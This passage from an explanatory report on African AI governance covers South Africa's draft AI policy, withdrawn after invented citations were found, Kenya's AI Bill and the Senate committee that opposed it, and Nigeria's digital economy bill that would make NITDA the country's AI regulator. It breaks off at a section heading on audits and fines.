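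Joint bargaining is harder to judge. The OECD lists taxes on locally earned revenue and conditions on market access among the few ways to influence AI systems run from abroad. A developer would lose little by leaving Rwanda, but it would think harder about leaving a continent of more than 1.46 billion people. The market is smaller than that number suggests, because many Africans are not online. The AU strategy puts the share online at half in one chapter and 40% in another, while the Institute for Security Studies gives 34% for 2023. Joint diplomacy has so far produced mostly general language. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, by Musoni and Mabika, recounts that the two sides reaffirmed their commitment to "human-centric, trustworthy AI" at the AU–EU summit of November 2025.

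Some critics cited by the Institute for Security Studies say that the AU is trying to regulate something Africa doesn't own. Countries regulate imported medicines and cars all the time, so this is a weak argument against rules, but it is a stronger one against the AU's hopes for AI sovereignty, which need electricity and data centres. National interests also differ here. South Africa and North Africa have 65% of the continent's power system and less than 20% of its people, so shared computing centres would be easiest to run there, but governments elsewhere would want the jobs and control. Egypt and Nigeria are building their own language models, and a smaller state may prefer a cheap deal with a foreign supplier to an "Africa-first" purchase.

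Foreign donors also fund much of the coordination. The AU wrote in its strategy that African AI should rely primarily on African investment, yet its *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) credits UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, with financial and technical support. Qhala, a firm helping Smart Africa write the council's strategic plan, raised start-up funding for the work from the Gates Foundation, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. Qhala is also preparing a governance toolkit for the council. Such help may be good value, but donors can withdraw it, and the OECD reports that development aid is falling.

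A binding agreement can also take years to come into force. If the AU adopted an AI treaty in 2027 and ratification took as long as it did for the Malabo Convention, the treaty would take effect in 2036. Kenya's parliament passed its Data Protection Act in 2019 without waiting for the convention. If it had waited, Kenyans would have got the law they now use to challenge automated loan decisions more than three years later.

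## What did South Africa propose, and why was its draft policy withdrawn?

In April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft AI policy that would have sorted AI systems by risk, left existing regulators in charge of their own fields and created seven new bodies. Sixteen days later, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal because some of the academic works in its reference list did not exist. In early December 2026, South Africa still had no national AI policy, and the public was not due to see a new draft before March 2027.

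### From the 2024 framework to the withdrawal

The process began with a discussion document in April 2024, followed by a National AI Policy Framework that August, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. The framework set out general principles for using AI responsibly across the economy, and accounts for South Africa's 2024 entry in the OECD's table of strategies. The communications department received 32 submissions on it, including from the Banking Association of South Africa, Microsoft, Huawei, the City of Cape Town and the Information Regulator, which enforces the country's privacy law.

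The department turned the framework into a full draft policy. Michalsons reports that the draft passed the government's socio-economic impact assessment in February 2026. It still had to go through the "economic cluster" committee, a Cabinet committee and Cabinet itself, according to Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
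|---|---|
| 25 March | Cabinet approves the draft for public comment, in a sitting combined with a special one on 1 April |
| 10 April | The Government Gazette publishes it, with comments due by 10 June |
| 24 April | The news outlet News24 reports that the draft cites fictitious works |
| 26 April | Malatsi announces the withdrawal |
| 5 June | The government announces that Cabinet has approved the withdrawal |
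| 12 June | The Gazette publishes the formal withdrawal |

Cabinet wanted a reworked policy that would set "national standards on the ethical use of AI", according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The formal notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), took effect two days after the comment period ended. The draft therefore legally stayed open for comment throughout that period, though few people had a reason to comment after the minister disowned it in April.

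### What the draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is 86 pages long. It would not have bound anyone even in its final form, since a policy is not a statute, but the department meant it as the basis for regulations and perhaps legislation. An explanatory note describes it as a "work-in-progress" with deliberately open wording, which the department expected to tighten after consulting industry and experts. The proposals fall under six pillars:

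- capacity and talent development, including AI in school curricula, supercomputers and wider broadband
- inclusive growth and job creation, including research centres and money for start-ups
- responsible governance, which covers cybersecurity, data protection and a code of conduct for AI professionals
- ethical and inclusive AI, which covers bias testing and much of the risk regulation
- cultural preservation and international integration, including tools for the country's 12 official languages
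- human-centred deployment, which covers human oversight, explanations of decisions and AI in public services

On risk, the department took "some inspiration" from the EU AI Act. The department's timetable refers to unacceptable, high, medium and low risk, but the draft has no equivalent of the EU's Annex III, the list companies use to check whether a product is high-risk. Instead, examples are scattered through the text, including credit scoring, law enforcement, health care, water systems, energy grids and "consumer decision-making systems". The draft also doesn't name any practice to ban. The department planned to identify unacceptable risks later and publish draft rules for them.

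The duties attached to high-risk systems are somewhat clearer. A Johannesburg lender that used software to reject a loan application, for example, would have had to notify the applicant in plain language, explain the decision well enough for her to challenge it, and name a person or body answerable for the system. One passage would have required notice whenever an AI system affected someone, without limiting this to decisions that software makes alone. That could have helped with the "solely automated" loophole in section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act.

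The department's promise of controls in proportion to risk is hard to reconcile with its call for gender and human rights impact assessments for "all AI systems", which would include spam filters. It marked several of the biggest choices "OPTION", including licences for high-risk systems and new legislation. The draft has only a few lines on the most capable general-purpose models. Because some of these models pose unpredictable risks, the department called for further policy and separate regulatory thresholds. Foreign providers would have had to meet local accountability standards, but the department did not explain how these would be enforced.

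### Seven new bodies and a multi-regulator model

The department wanted to set up these institutions:

| Proposed body | Main task |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates |
| AI Ombudsperson | Hear challenges to AI-driven decisions and provide redress |
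| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people when liability is hard to establish |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety and write guidelines |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track how efficiently public services work |

The superfund attracted the most attention. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* called it "something unheard of" and noted that its model, the Road Accident Fund, is "embattled". The superfund could help a patient whose hospital, software supplier and device maker blame one another for a wrong diagnosis. But the department named no source of money for it, whereas a fuel levy pays for the Road Accident Fund. Because the superfund would pay when blame is unclear, it could also give companies a reason to obscure their responsibility.

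Alongside these bodies, existing regulators would have kept responsibility for their own fields. The communications regulator, ICASA, would have overseen AI in telecoms and broadcasting, while the Information Regulator handled privacy, the Competition Commission handled fairness in digital markets, and the financial regulators supervised AI in financial technology. A National AI Regulatory Forum, run by the department, would have brought them together with the state research council and the trade department.

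In February 2026 Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, described this as a multi-regulator model "rather than a single AI regulator". The draft the department published in April was a hybrid, because the AI Regulatory Authority could have audited and certified systems in any field. The draft has no rule for deciding which regulator prevails if, for example, the Authority certifies a credit-scoring system and the Information Regulator then objects to it. It contains only a general promise that the department would help settle disagreements between sectors. The forum's list of members also omits the National Credit Regulator and the health products regulator, although credit scoring and health care are two of the department's recurring examples of high risk.

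### How invented references got through

A chatbot's language model generates text that resembles the text it learned from, so it can invent a citation with a believable author, title and journal for an article that nobody wrote. News24 found that several of the academic journals in the draft were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Other references named journals that had never published the cited work, according to TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026).

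Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* that "as many as six" of the references were invented. Six would be about 9% of the 67 numbered entries in the reference list. However, 28 of those entries are submissions on the 2024 framework, not publications, and six would be about 15% of the remaining 39. DLA Piper (2026) says at least 10% of the academic sources were invented.

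On 26 April, Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had gone into the draft without proper verification (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). A month later, he and his officials gave Parliament's communications committee more detail, ITWeb reported. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, said staff had used ChatGPT to edit the document. She also said the department had found the source of the fictitious references, but she did not name it because an internal investigation was still running.

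Malatsi told the MPs that nobody had declared any use of AI and that he had seen no warning signs. The department also had no system for detecting undeclared AI use or checking citations. "We did not individually go through the verification of each reference," he said, and he accepted this as a failure of his own oversight. Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* from a blunter remark the minister made in September. Nothing in this account suggests that the impact assessment, the committees or Cabinet were responsible for checking the sources either, so each could approve the proposals while assuming that someone earlier had done it.

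The department suspended two officials as a precaution. MPs worried that they would become scapegoats for poor oversight higher up, and Jordan-Dyani replied that the suspensions did not imply guilt. She also said the department was now enforcing an internal policy on staff use of AI.

### The redraft

In May 2026 Malatsi appointed a panel of seven unpaid outside experts. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs it. Vukosi Marivate, a University of Pretoria professor who recently joined a United Nations committee on AI, is a member, along with two lawyers, a digital policy researcher, a national planning commissioner and a cybersecurity specialist.

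The panel advises, and department staff write the new draft. According to Mzekandaba, the panel's members are to judge whether the old draft's positions are sound, say what to revise, expand or remove, answer the minister's questions and give a final opinion on the new text. They are also to recommend real publications to replace the fictitious ones. This last task is a little worrying, because someone looking for a source to support an existing proposal will usually find one. The panel can also recommend removing a proposal, which is the better safeguard, provided the department follows the advice.

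The redraft is behind schedule. In May the department planned to send it to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By late October the drafting team was working towards an internal deadline of 30 November, and the department expected to reach Cabinet only by March 2027 (van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). It is unclear whether the team met its deadline. The text will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). If Cabinet approved it at the end of March and allowed another 60 days, comments would close around the end of May 2027, and the department would then have to revise the text again.

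Parliament has not seen the redraft either. In late November officials told the communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs on it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). As of 24 November 2026, the committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which would be binding, unlike the policy. South Africa's constitution allows a parliamentary committee to introduce a bill itself, so MPs would not have to wait for Malatsi. But they would have to settle the questions the department left open in April, starting with which systems count as high-risk and which regulator has final authority.

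The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, seems open to regulation. In a July speech, she called governance a strategic advantage rather than a constraint on innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*).

### A failure of checking, or a lack of means?

Malatsi treats the episode mainly as a failure to check the draft. He told MPs that, until the problem with the references became known, much of the draft's substance "had not been widely contested". That is weak evidence of support, because News24 published its findings two weeks into a two-month comment period, when many organisations would still have been reading the draft.

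The footnotes give his view better support. The department's draft has 24, the last on page 21, and nearly all support definitions of terms such as machine learning. The later chapters on risk, regulators and new institutions cite nothing. Removing the invented references would therefore not change the proposals, because the department had hardly tied those proposals to evidence. Earlier in the draft, even the forecast that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030 has no source.

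The African National Congress (ANC), the largest party in the governing coalition, takes a harsher view. Its study group on communications said there was a wider habit of passing off AI output as "rigorous policy analysis", and questioned the "culture of diligence" in Malatsi's office. The study group has a political interest in blaming the minister, who belongs to the Democratic Alliance, the ANC's partner in government and main electoral rival. Responsibility also extends beyond his office, because a Cabinet led by an ANC president approved the same document.

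Still, there are signs that the department lacked broader capacity, as well as someone to check facts. Its timetable set aside the 2025/26 financial year for finalising the policy, but the draft appeared ten days after that year ended. The draft proposed seven bodies without estimating what any of them would cost, and left securing the money to the following year. In it, the department acknowledged that South Africa lacks "institutional capacity tailored for AI-specific risks". After the scandal, the department turned to unpaid outsiders to assess its evidence.

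Some of this is normal for a consultation draft, and using outside experts is often sensible. But a failure of checking explains only the references, not the missing definition of high risk or the overlapping regulators, so there is a fairly strong case that the department lacked the means to make this policy well. If the redraft has accurate citations but the same seven uncosted bodies, that would suggest the department had fixed only the embarrassing part. Malisa-van der Walt (2026), in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy*, argues that the redraft must also win back public trust, which will be difficult while nobody outside the process can read it.

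### Which laws apply in the meantime

The withdrawal cancelled no legal duty, because the draft had created none. Companies and public bodies that use AI remain subject to South Africa's general laws:

- **Lending:** Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act covers solely automated decisions. The National Credit Act also lets a rejected applicant ask the lender for the main reason in writing.
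- **Hiring:** The Employment Equity Act prohibits unfair discrimination, whether a manager or a piece of software does the sorting.
- **Public services:** Section 33 of the Constitution gives people a right to lawful, reasonable and fair administrative action, and to written reasons when a decision harms their rights.
- **Scams:** The Cybercrimes Act makes cyber fraud a crime, which can include fraud with a cloned voice.
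- **Faulty products:** The Consumer Protection Act counts software as goods and can make suppliers liable for injuries from defective goods without proof of negligence.

Competition law applies too, and the Competition Commission has used it for an inquiry into digital platforms. How well the privacy rules protect people depends partly on the Information Regulator's staff and budget.

These laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed. None of them requires a general check on a high-risk AI system before a company sells it, and an applicant who never learns that software scored her is unlikely to complain. The department had planned to start with draft rules against unacceptable risks, and Michalsons told clients to expect them by late 2026. That now looks unlikely because the policy has been delayed. Until such rules exist, social scoring, which the EU bans, is illegal in South Africa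 only where it breaks one of the general laws.

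## How would Kenya's AI Bill have worked, and why did a Senate committee oppose it?

A Kenyan senator introduced an AI bill while the ICT ministry was still working on a policy, whereas South Africa began with a policy and left a statute for later. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would have sorted AI systems into four risk classes, created a commissioner to supervise them, and punished serious breaches with fines of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. The Senate's ICT committee recommended dropping the bill because it thought the penalties and compliance duties were too heavy for a young industry and wanted a national policy first. There is no sign that the full Senate voted on the matter before it adjourned until February 2027.

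### The strategy and the High Court order

Kenya's National AI Strategy 2025–2030 acknowledges that the country has no dedicated legal framework for AI. Under the strategy, regulation is expected to develop gradually as more of the economy adopts the technology, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Earlier efforts had produced little law. Nation's *MPs review proposed law seeking to regulate AI use* lists a 2019 government taskforce report on blockchain and AI, a 2023 bill written by the Robotics Society of Kenya, and a draft technical standard from April 2024. The 2023 bill won no support from government, regulators, civil society or business.

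Three activists, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, went to court over the delay. They asked the High Court in Kerugoya, central Kenya, to make the government publish a draft national AI policy framework. They also asked it to stop the ICT ministry from deploying or authorising "high-risk" AI systems in the meantime.

Justice Edward Muriithi certified the case as urgent but refused to halt any AI systems. Nairobi Leo (2026) dates the order to Thursday 5 February 2026, and a report by Walter (2026), *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*, appeared that day, though some accounts give 6 February. Muriithi held that the request was too broad to grant after hearing only one side, and he made no finding on whether such systems violate rights. Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent* adds that he told the petitioners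 to serve their papers on the ministry, the Attorney General and Parliament, and set a hearing for 19 February. It is unclear what happened at the hearing.

The High Court was more willing to act against a particular system. In March 2026 it suspended an automated scheme for traffic fines. According to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*, the scheme imposed penalties immediately, which made it hard for some motorists to challenge a mistaken fine in time. The court could suspend the scheme without an AI statute because the constitution already guarantees fair procedure. Two cases are limited evidence, but a complaint about one system with identifiable victims seems easier to win than one about AI in general.

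### Who would have enforced the law

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator from President William Ruto's party, sponsored the Bill, officially Senate Bill No. 4 of 2026. It was not a government bill. News accounts disagree about which bodies it would have created. HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes a commissioner's office, an advisory committee and a separate "Artificial Intelligence Authority", and other Kenyan reports mention the same three.

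Clause 4 of the bill would create the Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, and clause 17 would create the Advisory Committee, according to the clause-by-clause reproduction in the law firm Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The Commissioner would set standards and run sandboxes. News reports gave these jobs to an AI Authority, but the bill contains no such body. Parliament of Kenya's summary, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), describes the same two bodies as Oraro.

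The Public Service Commission would have recruited the Commissioner. It would have had seven days to advertise a vacancy, then 21 days from receiving applications to interview candidates and send the president three names in order of merit. The president would have chosen one, subject to Parliament's approval. The bill required candidates to have a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management, and it set a five-year term, renewable once.

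The ICT minister, or Cabinet Secretary, would have had a good deal of influence over the Office, which the Bill describes as independent. The minister would have written most of the detailed regulations and passed the Office's budget estimates to the National Assembly. The president could have removed the Commissioner on the minister's recommendation, though only on listed grounds and after the Public Service Commission had investigated a complaint. Oraro thinks this process protects the Commissioner from arbitrary dismissal if it requires a high standard of proof. However, one of the grounds is "incompetence", and the Commissioner would have had to supervise AI that the minister's own department uses.

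The Bill gave the Office broad powers to enter premises and inspect systems on reasonable notice, demand records, summon witnesses, order changes and impose administrative fines. The Office could also set up the process for appeals against its own decisions. Clause 14 let the Commissioner delegate powers to other statutory regulators, so the Communications Authority, for example, could have overseen AI in telecoms. Regulators could therefore have shared some of the oversight, but only if the Commissioner chose to delegate. Oraro warns that the Office's work could overlap with that of the Data Protection Commissioner and the agencies that handle cybercrime.

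### What counted as high risk

The Bill's four classes resemble the EU's tiers, but they have much less content:

| Class | Description in the Bill | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Systems that "pose severe threats" | Prohibited |
| High | Systems used in critical sectors, including health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration | Assessments, records and annual reports |
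| Limited | Systems with moderate risks | General duties only |
| Minimal | Systems with negligible risks | General duties only |

The Bill does not explain which threats are severe. The EU bans nine named practices, whereas a Kenyan company would have had to wait for the minister's regulations and the Commissioner's decisions to learn what was illegal. The regulations could also have created exceptions to the ban.

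The high-risk class is wide because it is defined by sector. Read literally, it includes a chatbot that tells farmers when to plant maize. Clause 2 has a separate, narrower definition that requires "significant risks" to health, safety, rights or society, and the regulations might have used it to exclude such a chatbot. Oraro asked for clearer definitions and examples because vague categories could confuse companies.

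### What a hospital would have had to do

Suppose that a county hospital buys foreign software to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Health care is on the high-risk list, so the Bill would have required the hospital, as deployer, and the seller, as provider, to:

- assess the risks before using the software, and reduce them, including through human oversight
- assess its effects on human rights
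- make its decisions traceable and explainable
- keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years
- comply with the Data Protection Act
- make the software accurate, robust and secure against attack

The bill places all of these duties on "a provider or deployer" without dividing them between the two. This would have caused trouble over the training data, because the hospital has never seen it and the foreign company may not want to share it. Ngugi (2026) argues in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* that Kenya can't compel foreign model builders to open their systems for audit.

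The hospital would not have needed a licence. Because the hospital is a public body, the Commissioner would have reviewed its assessments, whereas a private hospital would mostly have checked itself and faced an audit later. The Commissioner would also have had to keep a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use. No clause required companies to apply for an entry, although some news reports describe a power to "register" AI systems, which sounds like an approval process. The Commissioner would probably have filled the register from the annual compliance reports that providers of high-risk systems had to submit.

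Clause 32 is harder to reconcile with the hospital's needs, because it would have required anyone designing or deploying AI to do so in a way that "enhances rather than replaces human capabilities". A hospital without a radiologist would buy the X-ray software to read scans in place of one. Whether that broke the law would have depended on regulations that nobody had written.

The Bill would have required providers and deployers of every AI system to tell users and affected people what the system does, how automated it is, and what they have done about bias. This is reasonable for the hospital but excessive for a spam filter, and the Bill made no exception for minimal-risk systems or small companies.

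The Bill also tried to strengthen the existing right to challenge automated decisions, such as the rejection of a loan, but the provision was poorly drafted. Clause 28 required the "user" of a system to offer human review and a chance to contest the decision. Clause 2 defined a user as anyone who interacts with an AI system or is affected by it, which covers both the lender and the rejected applicant. Read literally, the Bill would have required the applicant to offer herself a review. The drafters presumably meant the deployer, which in this case is the lender.

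The bill required the Commissioner to set up regulatory sandboxes for companies that wanted to experiment, and to give priority to products that serve national needs. It also encouraged cooperation with county governments on the sandboxes. Kenya's constitution limits the Senate to bills that concern the counties, which may explain why this bill mentions them so often.

### Deepfakes and other offences

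Clause 35 lists nine offences in two groups.

| Maximum penalty | Offences |
|---|---|
| 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both | Deploying a prohibited system; deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment or safeguards; breaking the conditions of a sandbox; failing to assess effects on jobs; unlawful public-sector use that harms people's rights or benefits; harmful AI content that uses a person's likeness without consent |
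| 1 million shillings, six months in prison, or both | Failing to make the required disclosures; breaking the Commissioner's ethical guidelines in a way that causes bias, discrimination or harm; obstructing the Commissioner |

A director or officer would have shared the company's guilt only if they knew of the offence and failed to exercise due diligence.

The deepfake offence would have covered anyone who makes or distributes AI-generated content using a person's image, voice or likeness without their explicit consent, if it causes or is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or a breach of privacy. A fake recording like the one of Atiku Abubakar before Nigeria's 2023 election would easily be covered. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the recording was likely to misinform, but not that it changed anyone's vote. They would still have had to find the person who made or shared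 it.

The Bill might also have criminalised satire, because a comedian who clones a politician's voice for a sketch does so without consent, and some viewers may believe the clip. The Bill left "legitimate uses" of image manipulation to regulations, so prosecutors could have brought a case before any exception existed.

The penalties also cite the wrong clause. They apply to "an offence under section 34", but clause 34 is about public bodies and creates no offence. The offences are in clause 35. The reference to job assessments is also one clause too low, probably because someone added a clause late and did not update the cross-references. The Senate could fix this with a short amendment. If it didn't, a defence lawyer would raise the error, since courts read criminal statutes strictly.

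### The committee's objections

The committee's report was due on 2 May 2026, 30 days after the Bill's first reading. The committee's opposition became public in October. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a sector "still finding its footing". It believed that the combination of fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would drive local developers out of the market. A second reason was public by 4 December. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that the committee wanted AI legislation to wait for a national policy.

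Much of the bill's text supports the first objection. A start-up that broke a sandbox condition would have faced the same maximum sentence as a company that deployed a prohibited system, which could discourage the testing that sandboxes are meant to encourage. A business that bought a customer-service chatbot without assessing its effect on jobs could have committed a crime. Although Oraro describes the ethical guidelines as non-binding, breaking them could have led to six months in prison if someone suffered harm. The Commissioner would therefore have written rules with criminal consequences without a vote in Parliament.

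The fines are less alarming than some reports suggest, because the Bill's offences carry only fixed maximum fines. Ngugi mentions fines based on a percentage of annual turnover, but this may be a confusion with Kenya's Data Protection Act, which does have a turnover formula. The minister would have set the size of administrative fines by regulation. Oraro found the punishments "reasonable and proportionate".

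A fixed maximum fine also burdens a small firm much more than a large one. Ngugi describes Kenya's AI sector as start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education, with thin margins and no legal departments. A $39,000 fine could close one of them but would be negligible for Google. The prison terms are also uneven, because Kenyan police can arrest a founder in Nairobi far more easily than an executive in California. The committee was therefore right to worry about local developers, though lower fines, or fines based on turnover, would have addressed this without abandoning the Bill.

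The strength of the second objection depends on what the policy would add. The Bill left most of its hard questions to regulations, including how to classify systems, how to conduct assessments and which decisions need human oversight. A policy could settle some of these in advance and resolve the overlap between regulators. But Kenya's legislature can pass a statute without a policy, and South Africa's experience suggests that waiting for one can take years.

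### The argument over legislating now

Karen Nyamu, the Bill's sponsor, argues that existing laws leave gaps. According to Nyarangi (2026), in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, the Bill's stated aim was to close gaps in the Data Protection Act and the Science, Technology and Innovation Act by making one office responsible for AI risks. Monyango, in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, argues that institutions must stay answerable for decisions on hiring, lending and insurance even when software makes them.

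The Kerugoya petitioners said that the Data Protection Act has no AI-specific rules on explaining automated decisions, on discrimination by algorithms or on assessing high-risk systems before use, and that no regulator has the expertise and authority to investigate. They are right that no Kenyan regulator has a general mandate over AI. They overstate the rest a little, since the Act already gives people rights against solely automated decisions and requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data. The Bill would have gone further by covering systems that use no personal data.

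Their most urgent argument was that deepfakes and disinformation could distort the general election of August 2027. The Bill would have helped with only part of this. A working regulator before August was never likely, because even if the Senate had passed the Bill in early 2027, the National Assembly would have had to approve it, the president to sign it, and the government to recruit a Commissioner and write the regulations. The deepfake offence needed neither a Commissioner nor regulations, so it could have applied as soon as the Bill became law. The government could also pursue the same end through the changes it wants to the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act.

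Opponents from the technology sector mostly objected to the burden the Bill would place on small developers. In *Kenya's proposed AI bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026), HapaKenya reports complaints from technology experts, lawyers and civil society groups that its provisions were too vague, too punitive or too bureaucratic. Civil society was therefore not united behind the Bill, and some critics objected on grounds of digital rights. In *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, Vellum accepts that human oversight is sensible for high-risk uses but expects the compliance work to hold back new companies.

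Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, gives the example of a university student who uses AI to write code or launch a small project and gets caught in rules meant for "billion-dollar tech companies". The example holds if the student released her own AI app under her own name, because she would have become a provider, with the same disclosure duties as Microsoft. But if she only asked a chatbot for help with her code, she would have had no duties as a deployer, because the definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal purposes.

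A law with a short list of high-risk uses, lighter duties for small firms and prison only for deliberate harm would avoid most of the critics' complaints. It would also meet several of the petitioners' demands, though not their demand for a regulator with the skill to enforce it.

### Where the Bill and the policy stand

In Kenya, the full Senate decides whether to accept a committee's recommendation, so senators could still debate, amend and pass the Bill. At the end of August 2026, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, from the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo, listed the Bill at its second reading, with no recorded vote. Senators debate a bill's general principles at that stage. The October headlines that called the Bill "rejected" were therefore overstated.

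Lack of time is now the larger obstacle. *Kenya Senate Defers Motion to Annul Six Gambling Regulations* (Tupikova, 2026) reported on 8 December that the Senate had adjourned until February 2027. That leaves about six months before the election, and unfinished bills normally lapse when Parliament's term ends. Nyamu or another member could introduce a new version afterwards.

The national policy has no published completion date. On 26 March 2026 the Senate's agenda included a motion asking the ICT ministry to develop a policy to promote AI and other emerging technologies. According to the motion's text in Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026), the lack of a comprehensive framework might hold back local start-ups, which the ICT committee later wanted to protect from the Bill. In July the government still described its approach as a dedicated bill combined with tougher cybercrime law, according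 to *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026). In September *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo) reported progress towards a policy. The framework against deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks that a government technical committee proposed in December is narrower than the national policy and would not replace it.

The committee and the petitioners both want the same document from the ministry. The committee wants it before Parliament passes any AI statute, while the petitioners argue that the constitution requires the ministry to produce it. Until the ministry finishes it, Kenyans have to rely on the Data Protection Act, the cybercrime law, the constitution and sector-specific rules. Those laws have already supported cases over Worldcoin's collection of iris scans and the working conditions of Facebook's content moderators.

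## What would Nigeria's digital economy bill let its regulator do?

Nigeria's proposed AI rules are part of a much larger bill on electronic contracts and online government services. The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would make the existing National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) the country's main AI regulator. NITDA could sort AI systems by risk, order audits, suspend dangerous systems and fine large companies up to 2% of their Nigerian revenue. In July 2026 a Senate committee chair said the bill was weeks from becoming law, but there is no sign that it had passed by early December.

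### What the National AI Strategy asked for

About 120 Nigerian experts wrote the first draft of the strategy at a four-day workshop in April 2024, according to NITDA's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR, 2026). The strategy's five pillars are infrastructure, ecosystem development, adoption, responsible AI and governance. Buza and Taha (2026) report that the final version came out in September 2025 and runs to 2029.

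The governance pillar calls for national AI principles, a framework for managing risk and an independent regulator. According to Mondaq (2024), the regulator in the 2024 draft would have enforced ethical standards, given guidance and mediated disputes. The regulator does not exist yet, and the bill would give most of its work to NITDA, which is not independent of the communications minister.

The strategy's status is slightly confusing. In March 2026 the minister, Bosun Tijani, expected the National Assembly to approve the strategy within weeks, and TechEconomy (2026) reported him as saying it would provide "legal and regulatory backing" for AI. Only a statute can do that, so he may have meant the bill.

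### Why AI is in a bill about electronic signatures

Sections 63 to 77 of the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) deal with AI, though the bill's long title doesn't mention it. Most of the bill's 84 sections have little to do with AI. They would give electronic records and digital signatures legal force, make public bodies put their services online, and create an exchange for sharing information between government databases.

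The government wants to replace a patchwork of laws with one framework. According to NALTF, the National Assembly's library fund, Tijani has also presented the bill as a way to help the digital economy reach 21% of national output by 2027. Under section 9, a commercial contract can be valid even if software concluded it without human review. Since a lender could make binding loan agreements this way, it makes sense for the bill to also include rules for the software that chooses borrowers.

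Politics is probably another reason for putting AI rules in a broader bill, because bills devoted to AI had made little progress. Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* lists one from 2021 that lapsed, two from 2023 and one from 2024. Lawmakers merged the surviving proposals in December 2024. A government bill that also gives businesses reliable electronic signatures has more potential supporters. But the AI rules can't pass until the rest of the bill is ready. In 2026, for example, senators amended the bill again to match a United Nations convention on cybercrime.

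### Duties now, risk categories later

The bill places its duties on "artificial intelligence agents", meaning people or organisations that develop, sell, deploy or operate AI, not software that acts on its own. A lender in Lagos and the company that built its credit-scoring model would both be agents and, as in Kenya's bill, would have the same duties.

Take the market trader whose loan application a scoring model rejects. Under sections 63 and 64, the lender and the software company would have to:

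- assess the system's risks and impact, in proportion to how dangerous it is
- look for discriminatory results, including indirect bias, and reduce them
- tell her clearly what the system does and where it falls short
- give her a way to contest the decision and get redress
- allow human intervention if the system could seriously affect her rights
- keep records that an outside auditor could use
- publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible

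The bill's duty to let people contest decisions would be stronger than the one in Nigeria's privacy law because it would also cover decisions that are not fully automated.

The duties also depend on an agent's "technical and economic capacity". This would spare small firms some of the burden that worried Kenya's senators, but a small lender with a bad model can still wrongly reject thousands of people.

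The bill contains no risk tiers. Section 65 allows but does not require NITDA to classify systems by regulation, with the minister's approval. In doing so, NITDA would have to consider eight factors, including the likelihood, severity and reversibility of harm, the system's autonomy, and whether it affects vulnerable groups. The bill bans no practice outright and has no list of high-risk uses. NITDA could therefore keep up with new technology without going back to the legislature, but a company could not tell from the bill which tier its product would fall into, if NITDA created tiers at all.

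The bill also defines AI very broadly. Its definition includes "statistical approaches" and "optimisation methods" as well as large language models, so it might cover a scoring formula that a bank has used for decades.

### Audits, suspensions and fines

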